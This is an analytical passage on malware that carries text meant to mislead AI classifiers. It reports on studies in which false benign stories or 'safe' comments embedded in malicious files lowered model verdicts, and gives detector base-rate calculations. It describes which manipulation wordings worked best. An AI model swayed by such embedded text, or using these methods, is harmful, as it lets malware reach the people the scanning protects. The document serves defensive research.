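A comment does nothing when a program runs, and an honest developer has little reason to write one telling an AI system that a file needs no analysis. Such a comment is therefore a much clearer sign of manipulation than the eight harmless items in the wallpaper app, each of which also occurs in ordinary apps.

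Talos finds new samples by searching for text addressed to AI analysis systems. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes its toolkit, which applies up to 24 filters to information about files, including text extracted from them. The filter for text addressed to AI systems is a simple adversary detector that needs neither the file itself nor a copy of the malware classifier. Some false alarms are likely, because AI applications contain their own prompts and a security tool that searches for these phrases may have to contain them.

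Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect text meant to influence a model, because it must be readable to work. But a filter also has to recognise what the text is for. It can easily find FRUITSHELL's comment in nine more scripts because nobody changed the wording. Text that falsely describes the program without mentioning AI would be harder to catch.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, tested how the wording of text added to malware affects a model's verdict. They added text that never runs to 50 malicious Windows programs, 35 of which Gemini 2.5 Pro had labelled malicious. Direct commands to the model changed none of those 35 verdicts to benign. A false story that the program was part of a security product, with innocent reasons for its suspicious functions, changed 30 of them.

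GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 labelled none of the 35 programs benign after the false story was added, but they rated 25 and 15 of them, respectively, as less than malicious. The text may not have caused all of those lower ratings, because the 35 were the programs that Gemini had originally caught, and GPT-5.5 Pro rated at least nine programs suspicious both with and without the text. The security-product story was less believable for 40 malicious Linux programs, many of which resembled malware for household devices. It changed 16 of Gemini's verdicts to benign, but one of the other models lowered its rating for only one program and the other for only three.

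Claude often treated the story itself as suspicious, on the grounds that legitimate products rarely contain text excusing their own behaviour. Choi and colleagues tried to get the same reaction from Gemini with a prompt warning that an attacker may control any text in the file. Benign verdicts fell from 29 of 35 programs to 15, a large improvement from a few sentences, but Gemini still judged 43% of the programs benign.

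Choi and colleagues recommend checking the claims in a file outside the model. If a file names a particular company as its source, the system can check for that company's digital signature and give the model the result. This resembles the mismatch checks on behaviour, but it compares a file's description of itself with facts that are harder for the attacker to fake. They did not test the idea, and signatures can also mislead. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) describes a backdoor whose signature named Dropbox as the publisher.

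### How often the text works

Talos found that the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That rate is low for an attacker who needs one particular file to get through, but adding a comment takes almost no effort, and the attacker can still use other disguises.

In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs customers' scripts on its network, found scripts that tried to manipulate its detection systems, and it then ran a larger test. *Adversarial deception* describes 18,400 requests to seven models about 100 malicious or abusive scripts, with varying numbers of comments claiming the code was safe. The table gives the results as reported in *Cloudflare finds AI code review can be fooled*.

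| Scripts | Share detected |
|---|---|
| No added comments | 67.3% |
| Comments in the "bypass zone", under 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Comments over 25% of the file | 97.9% |
| Comments over 50% of the file | 98.9% |

A few comments helped the attacker, but many made detection almost certain. The models had apparently begun to treat the comments as evidence of malice, without a separate detector. The drop to 53.3% may be partly due to file size, since a comment makes up less than 1% of a file only if the file is fairly long. The models detected just 12% to 18% of malicious files over 3 megabytes.

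The Talos, Cloudflare and *ALIBI* figures all come from controlled tests, and ESET inferred the purpose of the nuclear weapon comment from its content, so none of this evidence shows that the text has worked in a real attack. Whether GuardBreaker ever stopped a scanner depends on which model the target used and what its system did with a refusal.

### What a flag is worth when manipulation is rare

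Most of the detectors in the laboratory tests flagged around 5% of ordinary files. The following example is illustrative and shows what that would mean for a large service. Suppose that in one day a malware classifier passes a million benign files and 20 manipulated malicious ones. An adversary detector flags 5% of the benign files and catches 18 of the 20:

flags = 0.05 × 1,000,000 + 18 = 50,018

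share of flags that are right = 18 / 50,018 ≈ 0.036%

Only about one in 2,800 flagged files has been manipulated, although the detector catches 90% of the manipulated files. The table adds two higher thresholds with invented catch rates, and assumes that a sandbox takes five minutes per file and an analyst takes 20 minutes.

| Benign files flagged | Manipulated files caught | Total flags | Flags that are right | Sandboxes running all day | Analysts working eight hours |
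|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 of 20 | 50,018 | 0.036% | 174 | 2,084 |
| 1% | 15 of 20 | 10,015 | 0.15% | 35 | 417 |
| 0.01% | 12 of 20 | 112 | 10.7% | 1 | 5 |

At 5%, a large company could run the sandboxes but could not employ the 2,084 analysts needed to look at one day's flags. At 0.01%, five people could examine every flagged file, and about one in nine of those files would be a real attack. However, six more manipulated files would get through than at 5%. Returning to 5% to catch them would add about 8,300 flags for each one caught.

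If the sandbox wrongly labeled one harmless file in 1,000 as malicious, the 5% setting would block about 50 harmless files a day, along with at most 18 manipulated ones. In conservative mode, the same setting would block 50,000 harmless files. Deferral avoids most of that harm, but it makes 50,000 honest senders or developers wait.

A flag rate of 0.01% is one hundredth of the strictest setting in the ADD tests, where detection had already become less reliable. A filter for text addressed to AI systems might reach such a rate more easily, because few benign files contain such text. However, it can catch only attackers who use that kind of text.

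### Attacks that nobody reports

The example assumes that 20 files in a million are manipulated, but no field report gives the real figure. A company can count the attacks it has found, but a file that evaded every model and caused harm unnoticed looks the same in its records as a benign one. The targeted-attack malware that Graziano and colleagues studied went unrecognised in this way.

How researchers collect samples also affects what they find. The Talos survey's filters search for text meant for AI systems, so they would miss malware whose author only added harmless features to fool a classifier. Even when researchers notice added features, they may not be able to tell why the author added them. Packing, for instance, can fool a machine-learning model, but malware authors used it to evade signatures long before such models were common. The VirusTotal tests of PAD and ADD don't show whether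 malware authors add features to fool classifiers, because the researchers altered those apps themselves.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried to measure how much AI-related malware reaches real targets. Of 405 samples, only 12 had appeared on customers' computers, and the company's products blocked all 12. Most of the rest were demonstrations, tests of security products or ordinary malware with an AI brand name.

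The 12 cases provide little evidence about manipulation, though. The collection included anything with a connection to AI, even programs that only had "ChatGPT" in their file names. The customer records ended in June 2025, before the GuardBreaker and Gaslight reports. The researchers also started from samples that someone had already identified, so they could not have found an unknown sample that got past the company's products.

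Nasr and colleagues note that very few real attackers are known to have used gradient-based methods to cause harm through a deployed system. The usual explanation is that easier methods work well enough. A malware author who can evade detection by packing a file or trying random changes does not need to study the classifier. If so, adaptive attackers like those in laboratory tests may be rare now, but they could become more common if defenders blocked the easier methods.

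An operator could look for missed attacks by sending a random sample of accepted files for thorough analysis. If 1,000 sampled files are all benign, malware could still make up as much as about 0.3% of accepted files, or 3,000 in a million. Ruling out a rate of 20 in a million with the same confidence would take about 150,000 malware-free files, and the audit would still miss any file that also fooled the thorough analysis.
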